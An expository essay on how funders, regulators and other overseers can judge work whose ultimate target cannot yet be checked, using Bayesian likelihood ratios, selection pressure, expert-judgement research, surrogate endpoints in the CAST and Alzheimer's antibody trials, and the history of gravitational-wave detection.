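# Judging progress toward a target that cannot yet be checked

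## What an overseer can and cannot check along the way

Much research aims at a result that nobody can check for years or decades. A drug maker wants patients to live longer, a physicist wants a theory that holds at energies no machine can reach, and somebody has to decide in the meantime whether to keep funding the work. Regulators who approve treatments on early data face the same problem, as do people who train AI systems on work too long or too difficult to verify. The *target* is the result the work ultimately aims for. The *overseer* is whoever judges the work before the target can be checked, such as a funder, a regulator, a review panel or a trainer. An *intermediate result* is anything the workers produce along the way and offer as progress, such as a proof, a measurement or a prototype.

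In an invented case, a laboratory is developing an alloy for canisters that must hold nuclear waste for ten thousand years. It has had five years of funding and is asking for five more. Nobody alive today will see whether the canisters last that long. The laboratory's one solid result is a model of how the alloy corrodes, which has matched three years of measurements in hot salt water. The funder must decide whether to grant the request.

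### Three questions in one decision

Other chemists can check whether the result is correct by rerunning the code, repeating some of the measurements and looking for mistakes. They can usually finish within months.

Early results cannot settle whether the work is *on a path*, meaning that carrying on gives a materially better chance of reaching the target than the alternatives do. A canister can corrode just as the model predicts for three years and still crack in year four hundred through a process the model leaves out, however carefully an overseer checks the three-year data.

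Whether the programme is worth continuing depends on its cost, the value of a success, and what else the money could buy. A programme that is unlikely to succeed can deserve support if it is cheap and nobody has a better idea. Work that is on a path to the target can still be a poor use of money if it costs ten times as much as the next-best approach.

People easily confuse these questions because reviewers can answer only the one about correctness. A panel that spends two days on the corrosion model and finds no errors comes to trust the laboratory, even on matters about which the panel has learned very little.

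The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a useful distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it "as if it were true" (Laudan, quoted in Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, 2025). To pursue it is to work on it, and scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University (2017), describes acceptance as an attitude toward a hypothesis and pursuit as a practical activity that uses time and resources.

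Without the second verdict, no new theory could get started, because a new theory nearly always has less evidence than the old one. It can even make sense to pursue the less probable idea. Nyrup takes an example from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting false theories. The claim that all planets move in circles is less probable than the claim that they all move in ellipses, because a circle is one kind of ellipse. It is also easier to refute, so on Popper's view scientists should test it first.

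Laudan's rule was to accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is now solving them fastest. Nearly everyone now accepts something like his distinction between acceptance and pursuit, though not necessarily his criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule with the young field of cognitive science in mind. Reasons to pursue a theory need not be evidence for it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, gives the examples of a theory being testable or suggesting new experiments.

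The funder is judging whether the work on the canisters is worth pursuing, so it can pay for five more years without believing that the alloy will hold. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing over its rivals. A funder with a fixed budget has to answer the second question, which is harder. Fischer's comparison considers how much a project could teach, how likely it is to do so, and what it costs. Particle physicists weigh these factors openly when they argue over future colliders, which can shape a field's agenda for several decades and which somebody must approve before they yield any results.

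Occasionally, the likelihood of success hardly matters. Duerr and Fischer describe the "no-lose" argument for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at which physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Either finding the particle or ruling it out would have been informative. That argument doesn't apply to the canister laboratory. If its alloy is going to crack, five more years of matching three-year data will mostly have been wasted. The funder therefore needs to estimate whether the work is on a path to its target, and the corrosion model is its only evidence.

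### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a form that suits this problem. Write $R$ for the intermediate result. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{on a path}\mid R)}{P(\text{not on a path}\mid R)}=\frac{P(\text{on a path})}{P(\text{not on a path})}\times\frac{P(R\mid\text{on a path})}{P(R\mid\text{not on a path})}$$

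The left side is the odds after seeing the result, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the result's *diagnostic value*, which is how much more probable the result is if the work is on a path than if it is not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the funder starts with a probability of 0.10 that the canister work is on a path, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the work is on a path, the laboratory produces a matching corrosion model with a probability of only 0.6, because good alloys also have messy data. If it is not, the laboratory still produces a match with probability 0.3, because a model with enough adjustable parts will often fit three years of measurements. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the funder's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

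That is a modest gain for a result that every referee has confirmed. Even if the funder is certain that the match is real, its belief rises only to 0.18, because checking the result more carefully doesn't change the 0.3.

Now suppose that laboratories in this field learn how to produce matching models by finding out which alloys behave smoothly over three years and which test conditions give clean curves. They can do this even if their alloy has no future, so the probability of a match for such an alloy rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.09, and a match raises belief only from 0.10 to about 0.11. Failing to produce a match also becomes weaker evidence. It would have lowered belief from 0.10 to 0.06 under the old numbers, but now lowers it only to 0.09.

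More results help less than one would hope. If each result has a likelihood ratio of 2, four are enough to raise the funder's probability from 0.10 to above 0.5, but at a ratio of 1.09 it takes twenty-six. Both counts assume independent results, which a single group seldom produces.

### Selection pressure

Nobody in this story lied. Any referee who checks will find that each model fits and the data are real. But the population of results that reaches the funder has changed. *Selection pressure* is the effect of choosing or training work for the overseer's approval, and it favours whatever the overseer approves, including errors.

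This can happen even if no laboratory learns anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 laboratories are on a path, and each of these produces a match with probability 0.6. Of the other 90, thirty happen to be very good at fitting models to short runs of data and produce a match with probability 0.7, while sixty do so with probability 0.1. The average over the 90 is 0.3, as before. If the funder renews every laboratory that shows a match, it renews on average 6 laboratories on a path and 27 off it, and 21 of those 27 are the skilled fitters.

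In the next round, the laboratories off a path succeed with an average probability of about 0.57. One round of renewals caused this, though none of the laboratories changed its behaviour. A second match now raises the funder's probability estimate from 0.18 to 0.19. A funder that still used the old ratio of 2 would wrongly raise it to 0.31.

There is a serious argument that pressure of this kind can do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Hull argued in 1988 that scientists mainly seek recognition and that science is still reliable. Scientists who judge other people's work well, where it bears on their own, succeed more often, so they have reason to check it. This is a good argument about correctness, since a false result spoils the work of whoever builds on it. It is weaker for a distant target, because the failure may come too late to affect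 that work. For example, a second laboratory that uses the corrosion model in its own three-year study loses nothing if the alloy cracks in year four hundred.

### When nobody has the numbers

The arithmetic needs a starting belief and two likelihoods, and a real funder would have trouble defending any of them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy, calls the general condition *deep uncertainty*. It exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects the forces shaping the future, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. All three problems could arise with the canisters. Chemists may disagree about which process will eventually break the metal, or they may agree on the process but have no idea how probable it is. A leak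 in year 8,000 may also matter a great deal to one party and very little to another.

Reviewers can agree about the result and still disagree in this way. Two reviewers both accept that the corrosion model is correct. One starts with a probability of 0.02 that the work is on a path to the target, and thinks a match is only 1.1 times as likely on a path as off it. The other starts at 0.30 and thinks a match is 4 times as likely. After seeing the result, the first reviewer's probability is still about 0.02, while the second's has risen to 0.63.

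Lempert and colleagues recommend looking for *robust* strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best strategy under a single best guess. They note that robust strategies are often adaptive, changing as new information arrives. The canister funder, for example, might provide money for two years instead of five and then decide whether to continue.

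This is sensible, but it depends on the new information being useful. A funder that will decide in two years based on another matching model has only postponed its problem, because after a round or two of selection another match hardly helps to tell good programmes from bad ones. The funder would do better to name a test that a laboratory off the path would probably fail, such as predicting the condition of a very old piece of metal before anyone digs it up.

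### When to trust an expert's judgement

An overseer who lacks numbers usually asks somebody experienced. Two psychologists, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, expected to disagree about whether that helps. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast, without comparing options. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew each man, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. After several years of joint work, the two reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered.

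They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relations between what the expert can notice and what happens later. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. People who pick individual stocks do not meet the first condition, since any public sign that a price will rise would already be reflected in it.

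Judgements about a distant target tend not to meet the condition about practice and feedback. If a programme takes twenty years to succeed or fail, a reviewer may see only two or three outcomes in a career. The staff and the aims have usually changed by then, so even those outcomes are hard to interpret, and the programmes the reviewer turned down often have no outcome to learn from. There may well be signs that distinguish research on a path to the target from research that is not, but hardly anyone gets enough practice to learn them.

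The same reviewer gets plenty of feedback on correctness, because mistakes in proofs or measurements tend to come out fairly soon. Kahneman and Klein call this mixed condition fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little at others, and they think it is the norm. Kahneman worried particularly about professionals whose confidence rests on short-term tasks but whose feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Experts cannot tell from how confident they feel which tasks they are skilled at. Confidence depends largely on how coherent the evidence is, so flimsy and repetitive evidence, such as ten matching corrosion models, can produce a great deal of it.

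In some settings experience makes matters worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions kept coming true. A funder can make a similar mistake. Its money brings students, papers and conferences to the approach it favoured, and that activity then looks like proof that it chose well.

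A statistical formula often beats human judges when the cues are weak, mostly because it applies them consistently. But building one requires a body of similar cases and a reliable, measurable outcome, and a one-of-a-kind programme with a distant target provides neither. Both men endorse a more modest aid, Klein's *premortem*, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. An overseer could apply it to the evidence by assuming that the canister programme is not on track and asking how it might have produced the corrosion model anyway. The answers would at least be relevant to the 0.3, which ordinary review does not examine.

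### The nine cases

The nine cases that follow help show how much this matters in practice. Each was chosen because somebody had to decide before anyone could check the target, and because either the decision or its results were well documented. The target has since been checked in some cases, such as the heart-rhythm drugs and the gravitational-wave detectors, but not in others, such as string theory. Requiring good documentation skews the selection, because programmes that a funder dropped early rarely leave much of a record. The cases are therefore better evidence about work that somebody supported than about work that might have succeeded but never got funded.

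## Heart-rhythm and Alzheimer's drugs: a marker in place of the outcome

Investigators may have to follow thousands of patients for years to learn whether a drug keeps people alive, so drug developers often measure something that changes sooner, called a *surrogate endpoint*. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses Robert Temple's definition of a surrogate endpoint as a laboratory measurement or physical sign that replaces a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives". For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. A surrogate endpoint is one kind of *proxy measure*, which is something an overseer can measure now and uses in place of the target.

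Medicine is a good place to study proxy measures because investigators sometimes check the target itself afterward, as they did in the late 1980s for drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have premature ventricular beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers. The beats often go unnoticed, but survivors who had them died at about four times the rate of those who didn't, and many of the deaths were sudden. In the 1970s doctors found that the anaesthetic lidocaine suppressed irregular beats. According to the James Lind Library, it then seemed obvious that such drugs would prevent early deaths after a heart attack.

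Two newer drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than the older drugs, and patients tolerated them better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors then also prescribed them for benign extra beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes vigorous marketing and journal advertisements that played down the drugs' tendency to cause new rhythm disorders. The manufacturers estimated in April 1989 that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two.

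According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that these drugs reduced death rates. Beta blockers did reduce them, but nobody knew whether they worked by suppressing extra beats or in some other way.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients, described in its summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. In the pilot, encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed the abnormal heartbeats with no sign of major toxicity. The pilot was too small to measure an effect on deaths, so the institute sponsored CAST, which began enrolling patients in June 1987.

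### The trial

CAST enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. During a run-in period, doctors tried the drugs on each patient in turn until one cut the extra beats by at least 80 percent. Patients whose extra beats increased, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not continue. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had started the run-in by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 had passed it. The investigators randomly assigned each patient who passed to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a matching placebo.

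So, judging by the marker, everyone in the main comparison had already responded to treatment. If suppressing the beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

The investigators planned for 4,400 patients and three years of follow-up, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths. They designed a one-sided test for benefit only. Before enrolment began, the trial's independent monitoring board added a boundary for harm, though its members did not expect to need it. DeMets and Friedman describe what happened next in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

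In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labeled Drug X and Drug Y. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly, and in the other, 19 of 571. The members chose not to learn which group was taking the real drugs, because 22 deaths were only about 5 percent of the number they expected by the end of the trial. By January the gap had widened. The board learned which group was which in March, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, though only about 15 percent of the expected events had occurred.

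The final count for those two drugs covers a mean follow-up of ten months:

| Cause of death or cardiac arrest | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), counts all 89 of these patients as dead. DeMets and Friedman's breakdown lists eight of them, seven on the drugs and one on placebo, as revived after cardiac arrest. By either count, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

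A second trial, CAST-II, continued testing only moricizine and added a placebo group to the run-in. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The board stopped this trial too, in July 1991.

*Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that, at the peak of their use, drugs of this type caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States. That figure is hard to check. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 95 percent on placebo and 90 percent on the drugs. If that five-point difference had applied to all 200,000 users of encainide and flecainide, the drugs would have caused about 10,000 deaths a year. Many of those users were probably at lower risk than the trial's patients, but the estimate in *Testing Treatments* also covers other drugs.

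### What had gone wrong

The final report concluded that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. Cardiologists now have a plausible explanation, set out in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026). Flecainide blocks the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical impulse that makes the muscle contract. In muscle that is short of blood, the impulse already travels slowly and unevenly. Slowing it further can let it circle back and excite the same tissue again, which can start a dangerous rhythm. The drug could therefore remove harmless-looking beats while making a fatal rhythm more likely.

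Some evidence from CAST supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because it comes from a comparison of subgroups. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave, a particular mark on the electrocardiogram, and by 1.7 in the others. Heart attacks without a Q wave tend to leave more living muscle that is still short of blood.

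Doctors would not have discovered the problem in ordinary practice. They would have seen fewer extra beats and no obvious increase in side effects, since fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disorders were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo. Later analysis of patients from both trials also showed that those whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 percent fewer deaths from disordered rhythms than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared the two groups could easily have credited the drug for the difference, when the patients who responded were at lower risk to begin with.

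### Prentice's criteria

In the year the board stopped the first trial, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal account of what a surrogate must do. He required that a test of whether a treatment affects the marker should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria, which in symbols are:

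$$P(T\mid Z)\neq P(T) \qquad\text{(the treatment affects the outcome)}$$

$$P(S\mid Z)\neq P(S) \qquad\text{(the treatment affects the marker)}$$

$$P(T\mid S)\neq P(T) \qquad\text{(the marker carries information about the outcome)}$$

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S) \qquad\text{(given the marker, treatment makes no further difference)}$$

The last line sets the most important requirement, that two patients with the same marker reading have the same prospects whether or not they took the drug. Fleming and DeMets note that it is usually easy to show that a marker correlates with the outcome but hard to show that it captures the whole effect of treatment.

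To check the last criterion, an overseer needs data on the true outcome, which is what the overseer hoped to do without. A marker that meets the criterion for one drug can fail it for the next. Even meeting it does not prove that the drug works through the marker, because a third factor may influence both the marker and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out.

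### How a good correlate gives the wrong answer

An invented trial has 1,000 patients in each arm. On placebo, patients with frequent extra beats have an 8 percent risk of death and those with few have a 2 percent risk, the same fourfold ratio that worried cardiologists. The drug moves 800 patients from frequent extra beats to few. Through a separate mechanism, it also adds 6 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

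| | Placebo: patients | Placebo: deaths | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 900 | 72 (8%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |
| Few extra beats | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 72 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) | 1,000 | 86 (8.6%) |

In both arms, patients with fewer beats are less likely to die. The drug greatly reduces the number of patients with frequent beats, yet it raises deaths from 74 to 86. Someone applying the placebo risks to the new beat counts would have predicted only 26 deaths, with 8 among the 100 patients with frequent beats (8 percent) and 18 among the other 900 (2 percent).

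Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Prentice's last criterion fails in the example because patients with few beats have a 2 percent risk on placebo and an 8 percent risk on the drug. The drug does net harm whenever the risk it adds exceeds the expected benefit, which here is 4.8 percentage points.

Baker and Kramer showed in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) that even a marker that predicts the outcome perfectly within each trial arm can mislead about which arm does better, because the same marker reading can go with a different outcome once patients take the drug. A marker that causes the outcome can also mislead. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as the case where the treatment improves the marker on average and improving the marker improves the outcome on average, yet the treatment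 makes the outcome worse.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better marker reading must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the marker, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same reading. An overseer can check the second condition in a short trial, but checking the third still requires outcome data or a very good understanding of everything else the drug does.

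### The causal routes

A marker may be a symptom of the disease without causing the harm. A scarred heart, for instance, might produce both extra beats and fatal rhythms. Suppressing the beats would then leave the scar as dangerous as before. This would explain why a drug does nothing for survival, but not the extra deaths in CAST.

A disease can also cause harm through several mechanisms, only one of which the marker reflects. A drug may block only that mechanism, so the marker improves much more than the patient does.

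Fleming and DeMets consider the most dangerous case to be a drug that affects the outcome by a route outside the disease. They describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 percent. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall mortality rose by 1 percent. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. Lower cholesterol therefore predicted fewer deaths for some treatments but not for others. Baker and Kramer add the example of hormone replacement therapy, which lowered cholesterol but increased cardiac events.

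A marker can also make a treatment look worse than it is. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial of tight blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes. Early on, tiny deformities in the blood vessels of the retina seemed to be getting worse under tight control, but over the longer term the treatment clearly reduced vision loss. An overseer who relied on the early marker might have abandoned the treatment.

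One remedy is to compare results across many trials. If the treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more, there is some reason to trust the marker. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that candidate markers usually predict well which patients will fare better, but less often predict well which treatments will work better. An overseer choosing between treatments needs evidence that a marker predicts treatment effects, which most markers lack.

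### Amyloid plaque

Alzheimer's researchers had a better case that their marker was a cause than cardiologists had for extra heartbeats. The brains of people with Alzheimer's contain plaques, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. Rare inherited mutations that increase the production of amyloid, or of its stickier forms, cause the disease early in life. Many researchers therefore believe amyloid starts the disease. But plaque builds up for many years before symptoms appear, and the amount of it correlates only weakly with how impaired a patient is. So amyloid could start the damage but matter much less by the time a patient sees a doctor.

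Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that binds to amyloid, in two trials of nearly identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. It stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. The drug removed amyloid plaque in both trials, but their clinical results differed once the remaining data came in. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined very slightly more than those on placebo.

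In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel of outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no and one was uncertain. Their main objection was that Biogen had explained away the failed trial after seeing the results. The agency did not ask them to vote on plaque as a surrogate. In June 2021 it approved the drug anyway, judging that removing plaque was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and three of the advisers resigned.

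The plaque result was weak evidence on the point in dispute. Biogen had developed the antibody to bind amyloid, so the drug was likely to clear plaque whether or not plaque was still harming patients. In the terms of the canister example, the likelihood ratio was not far above 1. The scans confirmed that the drug reached its target in the brain, but they could not show that patients would think or remember better. The drug removed plaque in both trials, but only one showed slower decline, which made the marker look even weaker.

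Two later antibodies gave clearer results on the same 18-point scale. In an 18-month trial of lecanemab with 1,795 participants, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27 percent. In a 76-week trial of donanemab with 1,736 participants, the difference was about 0.7 points, or 29 percent. Both drugs removed most of the plaque, but they also caused brain swelling visible on scans in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo. Most of these patients had no symptoms, but a few cases were serious and some patients died.

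Unlike suppressing extra heartbeats, clearing plaque with these two antibodies was associated with a better outcome, slower decline. But nobody could tell from the plaque clearance how much slower the decline would be, and the difference turned out to be modest. Critics say that half a point is too small for a patient or family to notice. Supporters reply that a delay of several months matters to people in the early stages, and that the gap may widen with longer treatment, though the trials were too short to show whether it does.

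The marker is also unreliable when drugs lower amyloid in other ways. Several companies tested drugs that block an enzyme needed to make amyloid. The drugs lowered amyloid levels, but in some trials patients' thinking got slightly worse.

By 2025 regulators were arguing mostly about the size of the benefit. The FDA had given full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024 because of their effects on decline. The European Union authorised both in 2025 for a restricted group of patients, after its medicines agency had initially recommended against both. In June 2025 the body that advises England's health service on value for money issued final draft guidance against paying for either drug, because the benefit was too small to justify the cost. None of these decisions treated removing plaque as enough by itself.

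### A loan of trust

The FDA approved aducanumab through *accelerated approval*, which it created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial that measures benefit to patients, and the agency can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company never completes it.

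The argument for relying on a marker is strong when patients are dying. A person with an untreatable disease may reasonably prefer a drug that will probably help to proof that arrives too late. Long trials also slow research down. *Hard, harder, hardest* observes that scientists have to wait for the results before they can improve on a treatment. HIV is the best example in favour of using a marker. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets warned that protease inhibitors lowered the amount of virus in the blood only briefly, so this marker might exaggerate the benefit. Doctors soon began giving these drugs in combinations that kept the virus down, and US deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Many people would have died if doctors had waited for long mortality trials.

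Critics can accept all of this and still object that a drug's benefit is hard to confirm once it is on sale. Patients then have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly. Doctors also get used to prescribing the drug, as they did with encainide and flecainide.

Conditional approval worked as intended for flosequinan, a drug for heart failure. The FDA approved it because it helped some patients exercise for longer, on condition that the manufacturer complete a trial measuring deaths. Fleming and DeMets report that the drug raised mortality by 43 percent, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The condition protected later patients, but not those who took the drug before then.

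Cancer drugs provide a longer record. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 percent. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases on another surrogate, such as the time before the tumour grew. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were unresolved. A drug that has not shown a benefit may still have one, so 43 percent is a low estimate of how many worked. But an overseer judging the next cancer drug with a promising marker can start from this measured rate, whereas the canister funder had no way to get one.

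In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, but aducanumab already had that approval. Biogen had until 2030 to report on its confirmatory trial. In January 2024 it gave up the drug, saying it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments, and ended the trial before it could show whether patients benefited.

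## Gravitational waves: decades of funding before a detection

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which stretch space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles. Physicists measure a wave's strength as *strain*, the change in a length divided by that length. The strains that reach Earth are tiny. When Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland set out to detect the waves around 1960, other physicists expected it to take a century.

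### Weber's bars

Weber hung up aluminium cylinders about five feet long, fitted with crystals that produce a voltage when squeezed. A gravitational wave of the right frequency would make a cylinder ring like a bell. Heat also makes the metal vibrate, so he ran one cylinder in Maryland and another near Chicago, and counted only the moments when the vibrations in both jumped within 0.44 seconds of each other. *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000) reports 17 such events in 81 days.

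Weber announced his result in June 1969, and physicists had good reasons to take it seriously. His two bars were 700 miles apart, so a passing truck could not shake both. When his team electronically delayed the signal from one bar, the coincidences became rarer, as expected if something was striking both bars at once. The team had also looked for earthquakes, cosmic rays and electrical disturbances that might explain the events. Within a year, at least ten other groups were planning or building detectors.

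One problem was obvious early on. Our galaxy is billions of years old, but Weiss (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, explains that it would use up all its mass in a few million years if such strong signals came from around its centre.

The other groups did not detect Weber's waves in any of the six experiments that Franklin (2010) counts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. The critics exchanged data and computer programs and tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data. They also put pulses of known energy into their bars and confirmed that they could detect the pulses, which Weber's method could not pick up.

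In December 1974 Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, listed several errors in Weber's work in a letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. A programming mistake had created nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber had also reported coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, without realising that the two laboratories' clocks were set four hours apart. And his group could choose the threshold above which a jump counted as an event. Garwin's colleague James Levine showed how much this could matter by using random numbers, which contained no signal. He split them into 40 segments and, for each segment, picked whichever of nine combinations of thresholds gave the most coincidences. This produced an excess of six standard deviations.

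Weber replied that other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape, and that Garwin's own bar was among the least sensitive in operation. He also said that the excess with Rochester grew after his group applied all the corrections. This hardly helped his case, because an excess that appears whether or not the clocks agree is little evidence of a real signal. In 1976 Weber published data in which the excess persisted across a range of thresholds, but by then almost nobody was paying attention to his results.

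By 1975 physicists had rejected Weber's claim, but they had not given up on detecting gravitational waves. In a 1978 review that Franklin quotes, Tony Tyson and Robin Giffard called Weber's interpretation erroneous and argued that the field needed more sensitive detectors.

### A number to aim for

Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had meanwhile designed a different detector. It splits a laser beam in two and sends the halves down two long, perpendicular arms to mirrors that hang freely at the far ends. The returning beams normally cancel each other out. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, so the beams no longer cancel and some light gets through. *Dissonant Chords* (Bartusiak, 2000) recounts how Weiss identified the main sources of noise in such an instrument, and ways to control them, in a study of 1971–72.

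By the mid-1970s the theorist Kip Thorne had concluded that a detector would need to register strains of $10^{-21}$ or less, at frequencies between 10 and 1,000 cycles per second. That was a million times better than Weber's bars. A rough formula for the strain $h$ shows where such numbers come from:

$$h \sim \frac{Gm}{Rc^2}\times\frac{v^2}{c^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the source, $v$ the speed of its moving parts, $R$ its distance from Earth, $G$ the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. Two black holes with a combined mass 60 times the Sun's, circling each other at half the speed of light 1.3 billion light years away, give a strain of about $2\times10^{-21}$. This would change the length of a four-kilometre arm by far less than the width of a proton.

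The formula also converts a detector's sensitivity into a distance. Strain is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector that can register a strain half as large can detect the same collision from twice as far away. An overseer could therefore learn how far away the instrument would detect a given event before it had detected any.

This depended on the theory being right, which independent evidence supported. In the 1970s Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pair of neutron stars, the very dense remains of exploded stars, orbiting each other. The orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if the pair was losing energy to gravitational waves. Doctors had no comparable theory linking a drop in extra heartbeats to survival.

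The team could also measure the noise whether or not a wave ever arrived. They kept a *noise budget*, an estimate of how much each source of noise contributed at each frequency. In the first full-scale design, the main limit was ground vibrations below about 70 cycles per second, heat in the mirrors' suspensions near 100, and random variation in the arrival of light particles above 200. If the instrument was too noisy at some frequency, the engineers could use the budget to identify the likely source.

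Low noise can still mislead, because a filter might remove the signal along with the noise. Researchers can check for this by disturbing the instrument by a known amount and seeing whether the analysis recovers this planted signal, a test that Weber's method had failed.

### Whether to pay for it

Thorne's institution, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and MIT jointly proposed the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded prototypes since the 1970s, according to Live Science. Meanwhile, a German group had built a 3-metre instrument and then a 30-metre one to check that performance improved with size as predicted. The larger one was more sensitive than the best bar detectors.

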